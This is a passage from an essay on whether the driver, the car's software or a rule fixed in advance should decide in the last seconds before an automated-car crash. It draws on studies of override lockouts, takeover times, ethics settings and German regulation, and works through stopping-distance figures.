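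Veluwenkamp (2022), in *Reasons for Meaningful Human Control*, argues that a system is under meaningful human control only if it tracks normative reasons, the ones that count in favour of an action. On that view, a car that obeys a panicking driver's swerve into a motorcycle is not under meaningful human control, even if the steering works well. The theory therefore supports giving the driver the last word only when the driver has a good reason to override the car.

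### Blame and the duty to intervene

The remaining argument starts from the premise that it is unfair to blame people for crashes they had no power to prevent. *Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes* (2022) reports that the law and many ordinary people hold drivers of partially automated cars responsible, even for crashes the drivers could not reasonably have avoided. These drivers must therefore have the power to overrule the car.

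Legislators could instead remove the blame, as Britain has done on paper for a user-in-charge. Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin suggest a tax or compulsory insurance through which all users of automated cars would share the cost of crashes, whether or not anyone was at fault. But that does not help drivers where the law still holds them responsible, which at Level 2 is nearly everywhere. As long as drivers are held responsible, a car that could lock them out of the controls would be unjust, and in those cases this is the most convincing of the four arguments.

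Allowing users to intervene is different from requiring them to. Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin think a duty to watch the road and step in when necessary is legitimate if it reduces accidents and applies only where the person could reasonably have anticipated the danger and reacted in time. They call it a form of defamation to officially blame someone who never had a real chance to do so, because the state is falsely telling the public that this person killed through inattention. They therefore prefer the duty as an interim solution while the technology develops.

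Their test is even harder to meet when the person was told they could look away. A duty to take over is fair if the car gives ten seconds' notice that the motorway is ending. But if the van appears around a bend while the person is reading, as the system permits, they have no real chance to react and should not be blamed. Germany's duty to take over in "obvious circumstances" is fair to someone who ignores smoke from the bonnet, but unfair if only a person watching the road could have noticed the problem.

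The Ethics Commission wants designers to make abrupt emergency handovers virtually unnecessary, and it requires the car to reach a safe condition without human help.

Carmakers could still let a person who happens to look up in time steer around the van, without requiring anyone to do so. In Britain, though, steering would still end that person's immunity.

### Letting the car propose

In a milder version of giving the driver the last word, the car suggests a manoeuvre and the driver approves it. In *Towards Cooperative Driving* (2016), Walch, Sieber and colleagues tested this with 32 people in a simulator. The idea is that software may detect only a stationary object, while a person can tell whether it is a broken-down car, a crash or a badly parked car.

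The participants watched film trailers while the car drove at 80 km/h towards a broken-down vehicle. At 200 metres, an alert appeared for four seconds and the car began slowing to 40 km/h, which gave them 18 seconds in all. The car then proposed one or two manoeuvres, such as turning off before the obstacle, and participants could approve one or take control. They took another 10 to 11 seconds on average to choose, even though a prize depended partly on how quickly they did so. They accepted about 93% of the proposals that the car could lawfully carry out. In another 128 trials, every proposed manoeuvre broke traffic rules, and participants still approved a manoeuvre in 19 of those trials. Some had misread a road sign.

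The alert and the choice together took more than 14 seconds. A car heading for the van at 100 km/h would hit it long before then. Some of the delay came from listening to spoken options, so a simpler screen might save a few seconds, but not enough to make the design work in an emergency. The design suits obstacles that the car detects early enough to slow down and wait for the driver to choose.

*Driving Into the Future* (2020) describes a faster alternative from aviation called "command by negation", in which the car announces that it is taking command and proceeds unless the driver objects. The driver no longer has to choose from a list, but still has to notice the hazard and judge the response. According to the article, the time scales of driving will eventually be too short for any such human input. With the van ahead, the car would have to start braking before the driver could answer,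 so an objection would amount to an ordinary override.

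## The case for giving the car the last word

The opposite position is that once a crash is seconds away, the car should carry out its own response whatever the driver does. Engineers who study shared control defend this position, as do philosophers who think human driving may become indefensible. Their argument requires only that software be wrong less often than a startled driver in those seconds. They add that a driver's mistakes can kill people outside the car.

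### No time to judge

A common engineering principle is that "the human must have final authority over the automation". Inagaki and Sheridan (2012), in *Authority and Responsibility in Human-Machine Systems*, argue that this depends on the situation. A driver may fail to act, such as by not braking when the car in front slows sharply, or may act wrongly, such as by changing lanes without noticing a faster vehicle coming up behind.

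In either case the car can warn the driver or intervene. Inagaki and Sheridan compare the two using probabilities. A warning prevents a crash only if three things happen:

P(warning prevents crash) = P(software recognises the danger) × P(software reads the driver correctly) × P(driver responds properly)

Intervention works without the driver's response, so it prevents at least as many crashes as warnings do. If the software gets both of its steps right 90% of the time and two-thirds of drivers respond properly, warnings would prevent 60% of the crashes and interventions 90%.

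With the van three seconds away, the driver's response is the part most likely to fail. Sparrow and Howard (2017), in *When human beings are like drunk robots*, estimate that a person needs at least two seconds, and possibly more than 30, to regain awareness of the road. Someone who looks up from a book would have about a second left at best. Many people want to be able to override the computer at such a moment, but according to Times Higher Education's *Kant is my co-driver*, "this is exactly when human beings do worst".

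The formula covers only the benefit of intervening. Software will sometimes detect a danger that isn't there. If the car is designed only to warn the driver, the false alarm is annoying, but if it brakes hard, it may get hit from behind. Inagaki and Sheridan acknowledge this, and add that engineers tend to prefer false alarms to missed dangers. Their algebra shows that intervention prevents more crashes of the kind it targets, but not that it prevents more crashes overall.

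### A response worked out beforehand

A driver swerves by reflex, but engineers can examine, test and correct a programmed response before anyone depends on it. According to Times Higher Education, early attempts to program cars to minimise collision damage would have made a car hit a child to avoid a large box. Simulations revealed this flaw without endangering anyone, whereas a driver with an equally bad instinct would discover it only in a crash.

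One software fix can also improve every car that runs the software, since, as Sparrow and Howard point out, those cars effectively have the same driver. For the same reason, one undetected flaw puts all of them at risk.

Forethought can also go wrong, as it did with Uber's one-second braking pause in Tempe. Manufacturers also have their own interests, since customers dislike cars that brake violently for no reason. When Google (2015) asked the American regulator to accept cars without pedals, it described simulations equivalent to over three million miles of driving a day and offered recalls as the remedy for any defect that testing missed. The testing was extensive, but Google was assessing its own product, and a recall usually comes after the defect has appeared on the road. The argument from forethought is much stronger if someone other than the manufacturer has checked the results.

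### Fast and slow choices

Testing can't show which victim to choose in an unavoidable crash, so the argument for letting the car decide has to be that people choose better when they have time to think. Frank, Chrysochou and colleagues (2019), in *Human decision-making biases in the moral dilemmas of autonomous vehicles*, ran seven studies of such choices. In the first, Americans recruited online saw one picture of the car killing a pedestrian and another of it swerving and killing its passenger, and had to pick which outcome engineers should program.

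The researchers gave some participants five seconds to respond and others 30, with a countdown on the screen. They also asked participants to imagine being the passenger, the pedestrian or an observer. Among the 609 people in the analysis, 21.5% of those given five seconds sacrificed the pedestrian, compared with 36.5% of those given 30.

In the seventh study, 128 people each made 84 decisions in a Danish laboratory. The dilemmas varied the number of people at risk, whether children were among them and whether the pedestrians were crossing on red. The unhurried group now had up to 60 seconds. As observers, they chose to sacrifice the pedestrians in about 50% of decisions, compared with 39% in the hurried group.

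Having more time changes what people choose, but doesn't necessarily lead to better choices. When one person dies either way, someone who thinks passengers should bear the risks of their own car will prefer the choices people made in a hurry. The third study comes closest to supporting the argument because it set two passengers against one pedestrian. Among observers, 42% of the unhurried group saved the two passengers, compared with 26% of the hurried group. If saving more lives is better, the unhurried group chose better. But unhurried people were also more willing to sacrifice the pedestrian when the numbers were equal, so counting lives probably explains only part of the difference.

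In the laboratory, people favored themselves less when they had time to think, but they didn't stop doing so. Under time pressure, they were 23 percentage points more likely to sacrifice pedestrians when they imagined being the passenger than when they imagined being the pedestrian. With a minute to decide, the gap was 15 points.

The experiment also does not match the argument, because the hurried group was still choosing from pictures how engineers should program a car, with more time than the van would allow and no steering wheel. The study therefore compares hurried and unhurried choices about programming, not programming and a driver's reflex. The first study also excluded about a quarter of its participants for answering too slowly or too quickly for their group, so the groups may have differed in more than time. The laboratory study avoided that problem by repeating any dilemma that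 a participant failed to answer in time.

### People outside the car

If the driver swerves around the van, the motorcyclist in the next lane shares the risk without having agreed to it. Sparrow and Howard think people may have a right to risk their own lives, but a much weaker right to impose risks on others without their consent. The public tolerates the ordinary dangers of driving because people need to travel, but supports laws against drunk driving because the extra danger is unnecessary. Once cars can drive themselves with less risk to others, driving manually will also add unnecessary danger. Sparrow and Howard say human drivers will then be the "moral equivalent of drunk robots" and conclude that driving should be illegal. Müller and Gogoll (2020), in *Should Manual Driving be (Eventually) Outlawed?*, also defend a ban on manual driving in regular traffic, provided automated cars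 become significantly safer.

Like the child in Millar's tunnel problem, the motorcyclist hasn't consented to the software's decisions. Sparrow and Howard can offer only a lower risk, so their argument depends more on the software's safety record than on consent. They also concede that a small group of young or reckless drivers causes most fatal crashes, so a car could be safer than the average driver and still more dangerous than most drivers. They expect engineers to quickly make cars safer than most drivers too.

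A bigger difficulty is that drivers don't override the car at random moments. A car might have a better record than people over millions of kilometres and still do worse in the few seconds when an attentive driver wants to overrule it, because it has often misread the road at that point. Drivers might also do worse than usual when they override the car, because they are panicking. Müller and Gogoll leave this question aside, saying only that it is debatable whether people should always be able to trigger an emergency mode that gives them control. Someone could therefore support a ban on everyday manual driving and still want an override.

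Other road users also need to know what a car will do. Sparrow and Howard describe human behaviour as one of the hardest things for automated cars to predict. Automated cars could share their planned movements and travel in close convoys, because they would all brake together. A driver who overrode one car in such a convoy could cause a pile-up, which is a strong reason for a lockout there.

The argument from predictability is weaker in mixed traffic. Most collisions in early trials of driverless cars happened when the car stopped where human drivers did not expect it to, for example at an amber light. Drivers may also cut in front of a car that they know will always give way. With the van ahead, though, predictability favours letting the car decide, because a motorcyclist behind can see the car's brake lights but gets almost no notice of a driver's sudden swerve.

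### Overrides by mistake

A control that works in an emergency also works when someone uses it by accident, as George McGee did in Florida, or when someone wrongly thinks the car is making a mistake. Google gave this risk as a reason for leaving out the steering wheel and pedals. According to NHTSA's summary (2016), Google was concerned that occupants "could attempt to override" the system's decisions and make the car less safe.

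*Do you trust me?* (2023), a study by researchers at Virginia Tech and Ford, gives little support to the argument that the car should have the last word because drivers may override it by mistake. On a test track, a car that appeared to drive itself, but was actually driven by an experimenter in the back seat, braked or swerved at about 45 mph to avoid a cardboard box. Only two of the 34 drivers in the analysis intervened, and both did so safely. But the manoeuvres were moderate, and the drivers knew that the experimenter behind them could take control. In a simulator study that the paper reviews, between 16% and 26% of drivers intervened when the car braked hard for a vehicle cutting in, and some of those interventions led to collisions. Mistaken overrides are therefore a plausible danger in violent manoeuvres, which matter most.

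### Half a second without the wheel

Designers can prevent a mistaken override without removing the steering wheel, by having the car briefly ignore the driver's steering. Hesse, Schieben and colleagues tested this at the German Aerospace Center in *Interaction design for automation initiated steering manoeuvres for collision avoidance*. They began in a simulator, where the car steered around an obstacle that was too close to avoid by braking alone. Drivers could resist the wheel's movement, and some steered against it or held the wheel tight. The car avoided three to five out of ten collisions, depending on the warning it gave.

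The researchers then moved to a test track with a steer-by-wire car, in which software can override the driver's steering. They tested 45 drivers in three equal groups. Each driver was travelling at 50 km/h when an obstacle suddenly blocked half the lane. For one group, the steering wheel had no effect for half a second while the car steered away, and 14 of the 15 drivers avoided the crash. In another group the car steered but the driver could resist, and all 15 crashed, as did all 15 drivers who had no help.

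The researchers then made the car swerve for no reason at 30 km/h. All 15 drivers who could resist the swerve kept the car close to its path. None of the 15 locked-out drivers could, and their cars moved an average of 1.8 metres sideways in a lane 3.2 metres wide. The same half-second lockout had saved nearly everyone from a real obstacle.

Whether the lockout is worth having depends on how often the car swerves when there is no emergency. Suppose one in ten mistaken lane departures causes a crash as bad as the one the system is meant to prevent. Based on the test-track figures, the lockout would then do more good than harm if there were fewer than about nine false alarms per real emergency. On a road with heavy oncoming traffic, the limit would be much lower. *Interaction design of automatic steering for collision avoidance* (2015) describes letting the driver correct a false activation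 as the major challenge for such systems.

Inagaki and Sheridan favour a compromise called "soft protection", in which the wheel stiffens but the driver can override it by pulling harder. Under the alternative, "hard protection", the car ignores the driver for a while. They prefer the soft version partly for the sake of driver acceptance. In simulator experiments by Inagaki and his colleagues, drivers readily accepted a car that braked when they had failed to, but were reluctant to accept one that blocked a lane change, even though the software never made an error. But soft protection can fail to prevent a crash, as the test-track results show, because every driver who could resist the car hit the obstacle.

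### A car with no controls

Locking the driver out for half a second leaves them in charge for the rest of the trip. If the software gets stuck at a level crossing or heads for a flooded road, the driver can still take over. In a car without controls, a passenger can't take over even with ten minutes' warning. Panic and slow reactions are reasons to lock the driver out in the last second, but not when there is plenty of time.

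Removing the controls is therefore harder to justify, because the car has to handle the whole trip at least as safely as a person would, including breakdowns and odd situations that develop slowly. Sparrow and Howard argue that new cars should have no option for manual driving, but only once the software is safer. They reject designs that depend on human supervision partly because the person inside may be asleep, drunk or a child.

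Manufacturers may also want to remove the controls because, as Sparrow and Howard note, a car without them needs fewer components and is cheaper to build. The safety argument may still be right, but this saving is a reason to ask for independent evidence. In 2016 NHTSA agreed to treat Google's software as the "driver", but it refused to reinterpret a braking standard that required a foot control, so Google would need a new rule or an exemption.

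### The stop button

People in the car may know something that its sensors have not detected. According to a chapter on ethics in *Autonomes Fahren*, a volume on automated driving, the car sees in all directions and probably sees better in the dark, while a person can use experience to interpret the scene. A passenger may recognise that a man waving his arms is warning of a crash around the bend, when the software has registered only a pedestrian.

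The automated vehicles covered in the chapter all had a "big red button" that returned control to the driver. The chapter asks whether it is ethical for a car to hand back control when it predicts an imminent collision, since the driver may not understand the situation in time. A button that makes the car stop avoids that problem. The passenger can act on what they know without having to steer, and the car can choose a safe place to pull over.

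If the software missed the van, a gentle stop would be too slow, so the button would have to trigger full braking. On a dry road, that would take roughly 50 of the 85 metres available, so a passenger who pressed the button within about a second could still prevent the crash. But the same button would let a frightened passenger or a bored child brake hard in front of a lorry. Google objected to giving occupants any brake, because they could use it to override the system's decisions.

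A sensible design might offer a gentle stop at any time and reserve full braking for a control that is hard to press by accident. That would let a passenger correct the most dangerous kind of error, in which the car fails to brake for something it hasn't detected. It would not help when braking is the mistake or when the passenger is asleep.

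## The case for fixing the decision in advance

A stop button does not help when the car cannot stop in time, as in Ju and Kim's choice between a cliff and a group of pedestrians. The third position is that people should choose the rule for unavoidable crashes long before the trip, when they have time to argue about it, rather than leave the driver or the software to improvise.

Supporters point out that the alternatives are poor. According to the Oxford Uehiro Centre's *The Tunnel Problem*, an override may come too late for the child in Millar's example. Leaving the matter open doesn't work either, because every driverless car in effect has a crash setting, even if nobody chose it. Engineers who never thought about the child would still have written rules for braking and steering, and those rules would determine whether the child lived.

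A written rule also lets other people object before anyone gets hurt, which is impossible with a driver's reflex. But the people who write the rule can't know the details of the crash it will apply to. Most of the dispute is over whether the car's owner, its manufacturer or the state should write it.

### Letting owners choose

Millar would leave the most serious choices to the person in the car. Besides his argument from consent, he claims in Robohub's *An ethical dilemma* (2014) that the tunnel problem has no right answer, so an engineer who picks one outcome for every buyer picks arbitrarily. A very old driver might always choose to hit the wall to save a child, while most people might choose not to swerve, and Millar considers both choices reasonable. He wants carmakers to ask only when the stakes are high enough, much as doctors need explicit consent for some treatments and can assume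 it for others.

*The Ethical Knob* (Contissa, Lagioia and Sartor, 2017) describes a control that would let passengers choose in advance how the car acts in a crash. In its simplest form it has three positions. On "altruistic", the car always sacrifices its passengers to save other people. On "egoistic", it always protects its passengers. On "impartial", it counts everyone equally and minimises deaths, with a default or a random choice to break ties. A parent could turn the knob towards "egoistic" with a child on board and turn it back afterwards.

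Since a real car can only estimate what will happen, they also describe a knob that turns smoothly. Its position, *x*, is the weight on the passenger's life, from 0 to 1, and the other person's life gets the remaining weight, 1 − *x*. If swerving endangers only the passenger and staying on course endangers only the other person, the car swerves when:

*x* × P(passenger dies if the car swerves) < (1 − *x*) × P(other person dies if the car stays on course)

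Suppose a passenger sets the knob to 0.6, so that their own life counts one and a half times as much as a stranger's. Swerving has a 50% chance of killing the passenger, and staying on course has a 90% chance of killing the stranger. Swerving scores 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30 and staying scores 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36, so the car chooses the lower score and swerves. If the risk to the stranger were 70%, staying would score only 0.28 and the car would stay on course. A car that weighted both lives equally would still swerve. When an option puts several people at risk, the car multiplies that option's score by the number of people.

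Under this formula, a car with a selfish setting of 0.95 would kill a pedestrian for certain to spare its passenger a 10% risk of death. Contissa and colleagues doubt that this would be legal, and they leave it to each legal system to decide how much selfishness to allow. They also expect insurers to charge more for selfish settings, so people would at least have to pay more to put others in danger.

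Their main argument for the knob is legal. Drivers who stay on course to save their own lives, even if this kills several pedestrians, may be able to plead necessity, a defence for people who cause harm to escape a serious danger they didn't create. Programmers may not be able to use this defence because they are in no danger themselves. The knob lets the passenger, whose life is at stake, make the choice, so the defence might apply again, although the passenger could still have to pay compensation. However, the defence requires a present danger, and a passenger who sets the knob before a trip isn't yet in danger. A court might well treat the passenger more like the programmer than like a driver with a second to react.

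The knob would have no effect if the passenger were safe either way, for example if the car had to hit several pedestrians or one passer-by. Contissa and colleagues think the car should minimise deaths in that case. The law might excuse a human driver who stayed on course and hit the larger group, because it often treats letting people die as less serious than killing someone. But Contissa and colleagues argue that this excuse isn't available to anyone who chooses in advance, since staying on course is then as deliberate as swerving.

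The Conversation's *Self-driving cars need adjustable ethics set by owners* cites a survey on who should decide how the car behaves in an emergency as part of its case for letting owners choose. In the survey, 44% of respondents chose the user, 33% chose lawmakers and 12% chose the carmaker. The same figures appear in Robohub's *If death by autonomous car is unavoidable, who should die?* (2014), which reports a reader poll about the tunnel problem. The poll is almost no evidence of what the public wants, because only 113 people answered, all of them volunteers, and 93 were men. The invitation to vote also appeared inside Millar's article, so many respondents had probably just read his case for letting the driver decide. Even so, about as many chose lawmakers or the carmaker as chose the user.

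### If everyone chooses for themselves

Patrick Lin, a philosopher who writes about robot ethics, called adjustable settings "a terrible idea" in Wired in 2014. According to The Conversation, a carmaker could argue that it isn't liable for the user's choices, but a court could still fault it for offering them. If the carmaker escaped liability, the user would bear all of it, even if they had no well-considered view on matters of life and death. Lin also worried that settings could let owners favour people by sex, wealth or religion. The ethical knob avoids that problem because it weighs only passengers against everyone else.

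In 2017, the philosophers Jan Gogoll and Julian Müller made a different objection. They argued that everyone ends up in more danger even if each owner chooses sensibly. Pan (2022), in *Autonomous cars*, summarises their example. Three people travel in two cars, one person in one car and two in the other, and each person is equally likely to be in any seat. The cars then meet in a crash that only one car's occupants can survive.

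If both cars minimise deaths, the person travelling alone dies. If both protect their own occupants and chance decides which succeeds, one or two people die, or 1.5 on average. Each person's risk of death is therefore one in three under the first rule and one in two under the second. To see why owners would still choose the second, suppose that each car is equally likely to be the one that gets to act. Your own risk then depends on both your setting and everyone else's:

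| Your setting | Others minimise deaths | Others protect themselves |
|---|---|---|
| Minimise deaths | 1 in 3 | 2 in 3 |
| Protect yourself | 1 in 6 | 1 in 2 |

Your setting matters only when you are travelling alone, because a car with two occupants protects them under either rule. If you are the only person who chooses the selfish setting, you die only when you are travelling alone (one time in three) and the other car gets to act (half of those times), so your risk is one in six. If you are the only person who chooses to minimise deaths, you always die when travelling alone and die half the time when you aren't, so your risk is two in three.

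You are safer with the selfish setting, whatever other people choose. But when everyone chooses it, each person's risk is one in two, although it could have been one in three. Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Gogoll and Müller conclude that the state should require one setting for all cars that follows the maxim "Minimize the harm for all people affected!" Leaving the choice to manufacturers would probably not help. Contissa and colleagues expect competition for buyers to push manufacturers towards protecting passengers.

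The reasoning is sound if people are equally likely to be in any seat, but many aren't. In this example, someone who always drives alone would certainly die under the mandatory rule but would have an even chance of surviving if everyone were selfish. A mandate would reduce total deaths, but people who travel in full cars would gain at the expense of people who travel alone.

A state would also have to decide what counts as minimising harm. Suppose staying on course gives one pedestrian a 90% chance of dying, while swerving gives each of three passers-by a 60% chance. Staying would cause 0.9 deaths on average and swerving 1.8, so a car that minimises deaths would stay on course. The philosopher Derek Leben has proposed an algorithm based on John Rawls's theory of justice. It makes the worst-off person as well off as possible, so it would swerve, because no passer-by faces a risk as high as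 90%. Contissa and colleagues find this counterintuitive. Someone who didn't know which of the four people they would be would have a 45% chance of dying if the car swerved and a 22.5% chance if it stayed on course.

### The car people approve of and the car they would buy

Gogoll and Müller also assume that owners would choose selfishly. Bracanović, in *No Ethics Settings for Autonomous Vehicles*, cites a poll in which 64% of participants would sacrifice a child to save themselves. The figure probably comes from Robohub's reader poll, which found the same share. *The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles* (Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan, 2015) provides much better evidence. The journal Science published it in 2016, and Science in the Classroom's *Driving on autopilot* reprints it with notes. It reports six online surveys of 1,928 people in the United States, who were not a representative sample.

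In the first survey, 76% of 182 people thought it more moral for a car to sacrifice its one passenger than to kill ten pedestrians. Asked how engineers should program cars, on a scale from 0 (protect the passenger at all costs) to 100 (minimise casualties), they gave a median answer of 85, and 67% expected engineers to program cars to minimise casualties. Approval depended heavily on how many pedestrians would be saved. In the second survey, only 23% approved of sacrificing the passenger to save one pedestrian.

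The third survey asked people to imagine riding in the car, some of them with a relative. Those who imagined a relative on board still rated the sacrifice as more moral than not. But when asked how likely they were to buy a car that would make it, they gave a median answer of 19 out of 100, compared with 50 for a car that would protect its passengers even if 10 or 20 pedestrians died. In the fourth survey, people divided 100 points among different ways to program a car. A car that would kill its passenger to save ten people received a median of 50 points for morality and 50 as a car for others to have, but only 33 as a car to buy.

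The last two surveys asked about regulation. People thought the sacrifice equally moral whether a human driver or an algorithm made it. They were more willing to require it of the algorithm, but average support still stayed below the midpoint of the scale. In the sixth survey, the median likelihood of considering a driverless car was 59 out of 100 without such a regulation and 21 with it. Bonnefon and colleagues conclude that a mandate could cause more deaths than it prevents if it delays the adoption of safer cars.

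That warning is serious, but the surveys can't show that it would come true. Participants rated the car right after imagining it killing them, or them and their child, and without knowing its price or safety record. Real buyers would probably hear much more about how seldom the car crashes. The researchers say that attitudes at the start of a public debate may not last.

The sixth survey also put every participant inside the car, whereas Gogoll and Müller's argument is about people who don't know whether they will be inside or outside it. Someone who dislikes the rule as a passenger might accept it after considering that they are sometimes a pedestrian too.

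A law could change attitudes too. *Law's Halo and the Moral Machine* (Huang, 2019) found evidence that the law can influence people's moral judgement of a driverless car that sacrifices its passenger to save more people. If that effect is strong outside surveys, opposition to a mandate could weaken once the law is in force. Weaker opposition would not necessarily make people buy the car, because participants in Bonnefon's surveys thought the sacrifice was moral but still didn't want to buy a car programmed to make it.

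### The German rules

Germany has gone further than most countries in limiting crash settings. Its Ethics Commission had doubts about programming a choice between lives, but it issued rules for the software in 2017. Cars must put human life before animals and property. They may not distinguish between people by age, gender, or physical or mental constitution, according to a summary by iMOVE, an Australian transport research centre. Engineers may not offset victims against one another, although general programming to reduce the number of injuries may be justifiable. People who help create the risk of a journey must not sacrifice people who do not.

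These rules differ from what many people say they prefer. Rafiee's *Ethics of Autonomous Vehicles* reports that players of the online game Moral Machine most strongly preferred sparing people over animals, more lives over fewer and the young over the old. Preferences varied between parts of the world. The German rules also put people before animals, but they forbid favouring the young over the old. That ban seems right, because wide support for killing the old doesn't make it fair to them.

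The commission's position on numbers is harder to follow, because it prohibits offsetting victims against one another but may allow a car to reduce casualties. In TUM's interview *World's first ethical guidelines for automated driving*, a commission member compares this with a hijacked plane. Germany's constitutional court has ruled that the state may not shoot down such a plane, even to save a larger number of people on the ground. The people on the plane are identifiable, whereas engineers who program cars to reduce casualties don't know who the victims will be.

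Bracanović gives a reason to doubt that anonymity is enough, using the "survival lottery", a thought experiment by the philosopher John Harris. Everyone gets a number, and when two or more patients are dying for lack of organs, a computer picks a healthy person at random and doctors kill that person to save the patients. Nobody knows the victim in advance and more people survive overall, yet most people find the scheme appalling. Bracanović argues that a mandatory crash setting would create similar terror, because anyone might die for being in the wrong street at the wrong time.

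The comparison works well for a pedestrian on the pavement, whom the car would kill to save people in the road. It works less well for people already in the car's path, since the car isn't bringing danger to someone who was safe. The commission's protection for people who did not create the risk fits this distinction. That protection would also rule out the most selfish settings on the ethical knob, because passengers, unlike bystanders, help to create the risk.

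The commission also opposed having the state prescribe a "correct" ethical choice for everyone, which it considered very paternalistic. Germany's 2021 law on driverless cars requires Level 4 cars to give human life the highest priority and bans weighing lives by personal characteristics, but it doesn't say whether a car should save two people rather than one. Kirchmair (2023), in *How to Regulate Moral Dilemmas Involving Self-Driving Cars*, refers to the law's "(non-)regulation" of such dilemmas.

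### Leaving it to chance or the brakes

If neither owners nor the state should rank lives, the car could choose at random. In a survey published in 2025, Rafiee presented Australians with six unavoidable crash scenarios, each with a note on the legal position. Participants could pick an outcome or let the car choose randomly among the justifiable ones. Random choice was the most popular answer in five of the six.

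The exception was a crash in which a pallet falls off a lorry. The car could kill its passenger, swerve and kill a motorcyclist without a helmet, or swerve and badly injure one in full protective gear. Most participants chose to hit the protected rider, evidently because they preferred an injury to a death. But as a general rule, this choice would penalise riders for wearing a helmet and might persuade some to leave it off.

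When Rafiee set aside the random option, participants tended to protect people who had done nothing wrong. They preferred that a car with failed brakes go over a cliff with its passenger rather than hit a bystander, and that it hit five people crossing illegally rather than swerve into one cyclist. The second preference is the opposite of minimising deaths, and it may partly reflect the legal notes, which told participants who was at fault. The Moral Machine's results give less reason to expect that preference.

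Random choice can't favour the rich or the young, and pedestrians can't step out in front of a car knowing it will spare them. But it also ignores differences that should matter, such as whether the crash kills one person or five. The survey is weak evidence that people want random choice. Rafiee reports neither the sample size nor the percentages, so its lead over other answers could be small, and some participants may have picked it to avoid choosing a victim themselves. Rafiee proposes it only as a last resort, for crashes that the other rules can't settle or that leave the car too little time to apply them.

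Bracanović would instead give cars no rules for choosing between lives. He rejects personal settings because owners would use strangers as a means of saving themselves, and mandatory ones because the state would do the same to whomever it sacrificed. He argues that more time to think would not help. Even if a committee of experts could freeze time during a crash and deliberate for as long as they liked, picking a victim without asking the people involved would still use that person merely as a means. This challenges the whole case for fixing the decision in advance, which assumes that the main problem with a driver's choice is haste.

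Bracanović accepts that a mandatory setting would save the most lives, but thinks the moral damage outweighs the gain. He doesn't say what a car without ethics settings should do when the child falls at the tunnel entrance. The car has to brake, swerve or carry on, so engineers have to choose a default.

Braking in lane is the most obvious default, and some evidence suggests people would accept it. *How Should Autonomous Cars Drive?* (Meder, Fleischhut and colleagues, 2019) reports two experiments with 1,638 people. In the first, a car could either brake in its lane or swerve, and either action might cause a collision. People's preferences varied considerably with the probabilities of a collision when these were given, but varied less when they were unknown. Overall, participants treated staying in lane and braking as a reasonable default, even when it didn't minimise the expected harm.

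In the second experiment, people judged the car after it had hit someone. A bad outcome affected their judgement less if the car had stayed in its lane than if it had swerved. That makes braking without swerving attractive to the manufacturer as well, which will have to defend the car's behaviour after a death. This policy is also easy to explain to buyers and doesn't require the car to recognise anyone's age or count the people on the pavement. But it will sometimes kill more people than swerving would.

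### How often a setting would matter

The practical objection to this debate is that crashes almost never involve a choice between known victims. *Of Trolleys and Self-Driving Cars* follows what it calls the dominant view, that automated driving will create such dilemmas, but notes that the philosopher Johannes Himmelreich disagrees. Bonnefon and colleagues reply that even unlikely events will happen with millions of driverless cars on the road.

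That is a good reason to have a rule, but not to spend much effort perfecting it or to risk putting buyers off. A mandatory setting that saved a few lives a year but delayed cars that prevent thousands of deaths would lead to far more deaths than it prevented. The same reasoning counts against the ethical knob. Asking every owner whether they would kill a child to save themselves would draw attention to a remote danger, and the answer would almost never affect what the car did.

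Rules for distributing risk could matter much more often than rules for the tunnel problem. Bracanović quotes a later example from Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan, in which two companies sell cars that each prevent 80% of road deaths. In the remaining crashes, equal numbers of passengers and pedestrians die with one company's cars. With the other company's cars, nine pedestrians die for every passenger, and buyers strongly prefer these cars. The same pattern could emerge over millions of journeys without any car facing such a dilemma, if cars slightly favoured their passengers each time they decided how hard to brake or how much room to leave a cyclist.

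A regulator could look for such a pattern in crash records without deciding who should die at the tunnel entrance. It could then limit how much risk a car may shift from its passengers to other people, whatever setting the owner or manufacturer chose.

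## Who avoids more harm in the last seconds

In an ordinary emergency, harm depends mainly on how soon braking starts. Software usually brakes sooner than a person, if it recognises the danger. Whether drivers should be able to overrule it depends on how often it misses a danger and what drivers do after taking control.

### Braking for the van

Suppose the bend is tighter than before, so the broken-down van comes into view 70 metres ahead instead of 85. The car is travelling at 100 km/h, or 27.8 metres per second, and can slow down at 8 metres per second squared on the dry road. Its stopping distance has two parts:

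stopping distance = speed × reaction time + speed² ÷ (2 × deceleration)

The second part is about 48 metres whoever brakes. Only the first part differs:

| Who brakes | Assumed reaction time | Distance before braking | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | 0.3 s | 8 m | Stops after about 57 m |
| Attentive driver | 1.5 s | 42 m | Hits the van at about 64 km/h |
| Distracted driver | 3 s | 83 m | Hits the van at 100 km/h, before braking |

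Anyone would have to brake within about 0.8 seconds to stop in time. The attentive driver still makes the crash much less severe, because a car at 64 km/h has only about 41% of the kinetic energy it has at 100 km/h. Distance also matters a lot, since the same driver would hit the van at about 32 km/h with the original 85 metres.

The reaction times in the table are assumptions, but the attentive driver's is close to what researchers measure. *Event-Based Safety Indicator Analysis of a Surround View Monitoring (SVM)-Based Pedestrian Detection* gives an average of 1.25 to 1.5 seconds in normal driving. Road designers assume 2.5 seconds to allow for slower people, and a driver that slow would hit the van at almost full speed. Experts who reconstruct accidents use 0.8 to 1.3 seconds for braking, according to *Influences of Vehicle Communication on Human Driving Reactions*. A driver who reacted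 in 0.8 seconds would hit the van at about 10 km/h, and one who took 1.3 seconds would hit it at about 54 km/h.

The assumption for the software is more generous. Timing starts when the van comes into view, and the software is assumed to recognise it at once. In Tempe, Uber's software took 4.4 seconds from first detecting the woman to registering an imminent collision, which is slower than the distracted driver in the table.

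### How long a takeover takes

Those measurements come from people who were already driving. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 experiments on people who had to take over from automation at Level 2 or higher. Nearly all used simulators. Take-over time was measured from a takeover request or a visible hazard until the driver braked, steered or pressed a button.

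Across 520 experimental conditions, the average takeover time was 2.72 seconds. By then the car in the example would have reached the van. The averages for individual conditions ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, but the slowest came from an experiment with a 60-second countdown, in which drivers had no reason to hurry. In urgent situations the average was 2.25 seconds, and a driver who took that long would hit the van at about 92 km/h. When drivers were holding a device such as a phone, the average was 3.61 seconds.

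Surprised drivers on real roads may well be slower than the average for urgent takeovers. People took over about a second faster the second time they faced a takeover situation in an experiment, and most of the experiments tested the same people more than once. People also took over about 0.6 seconds faster when the car asked them to, and a car that hasn't detected the van won't ask.

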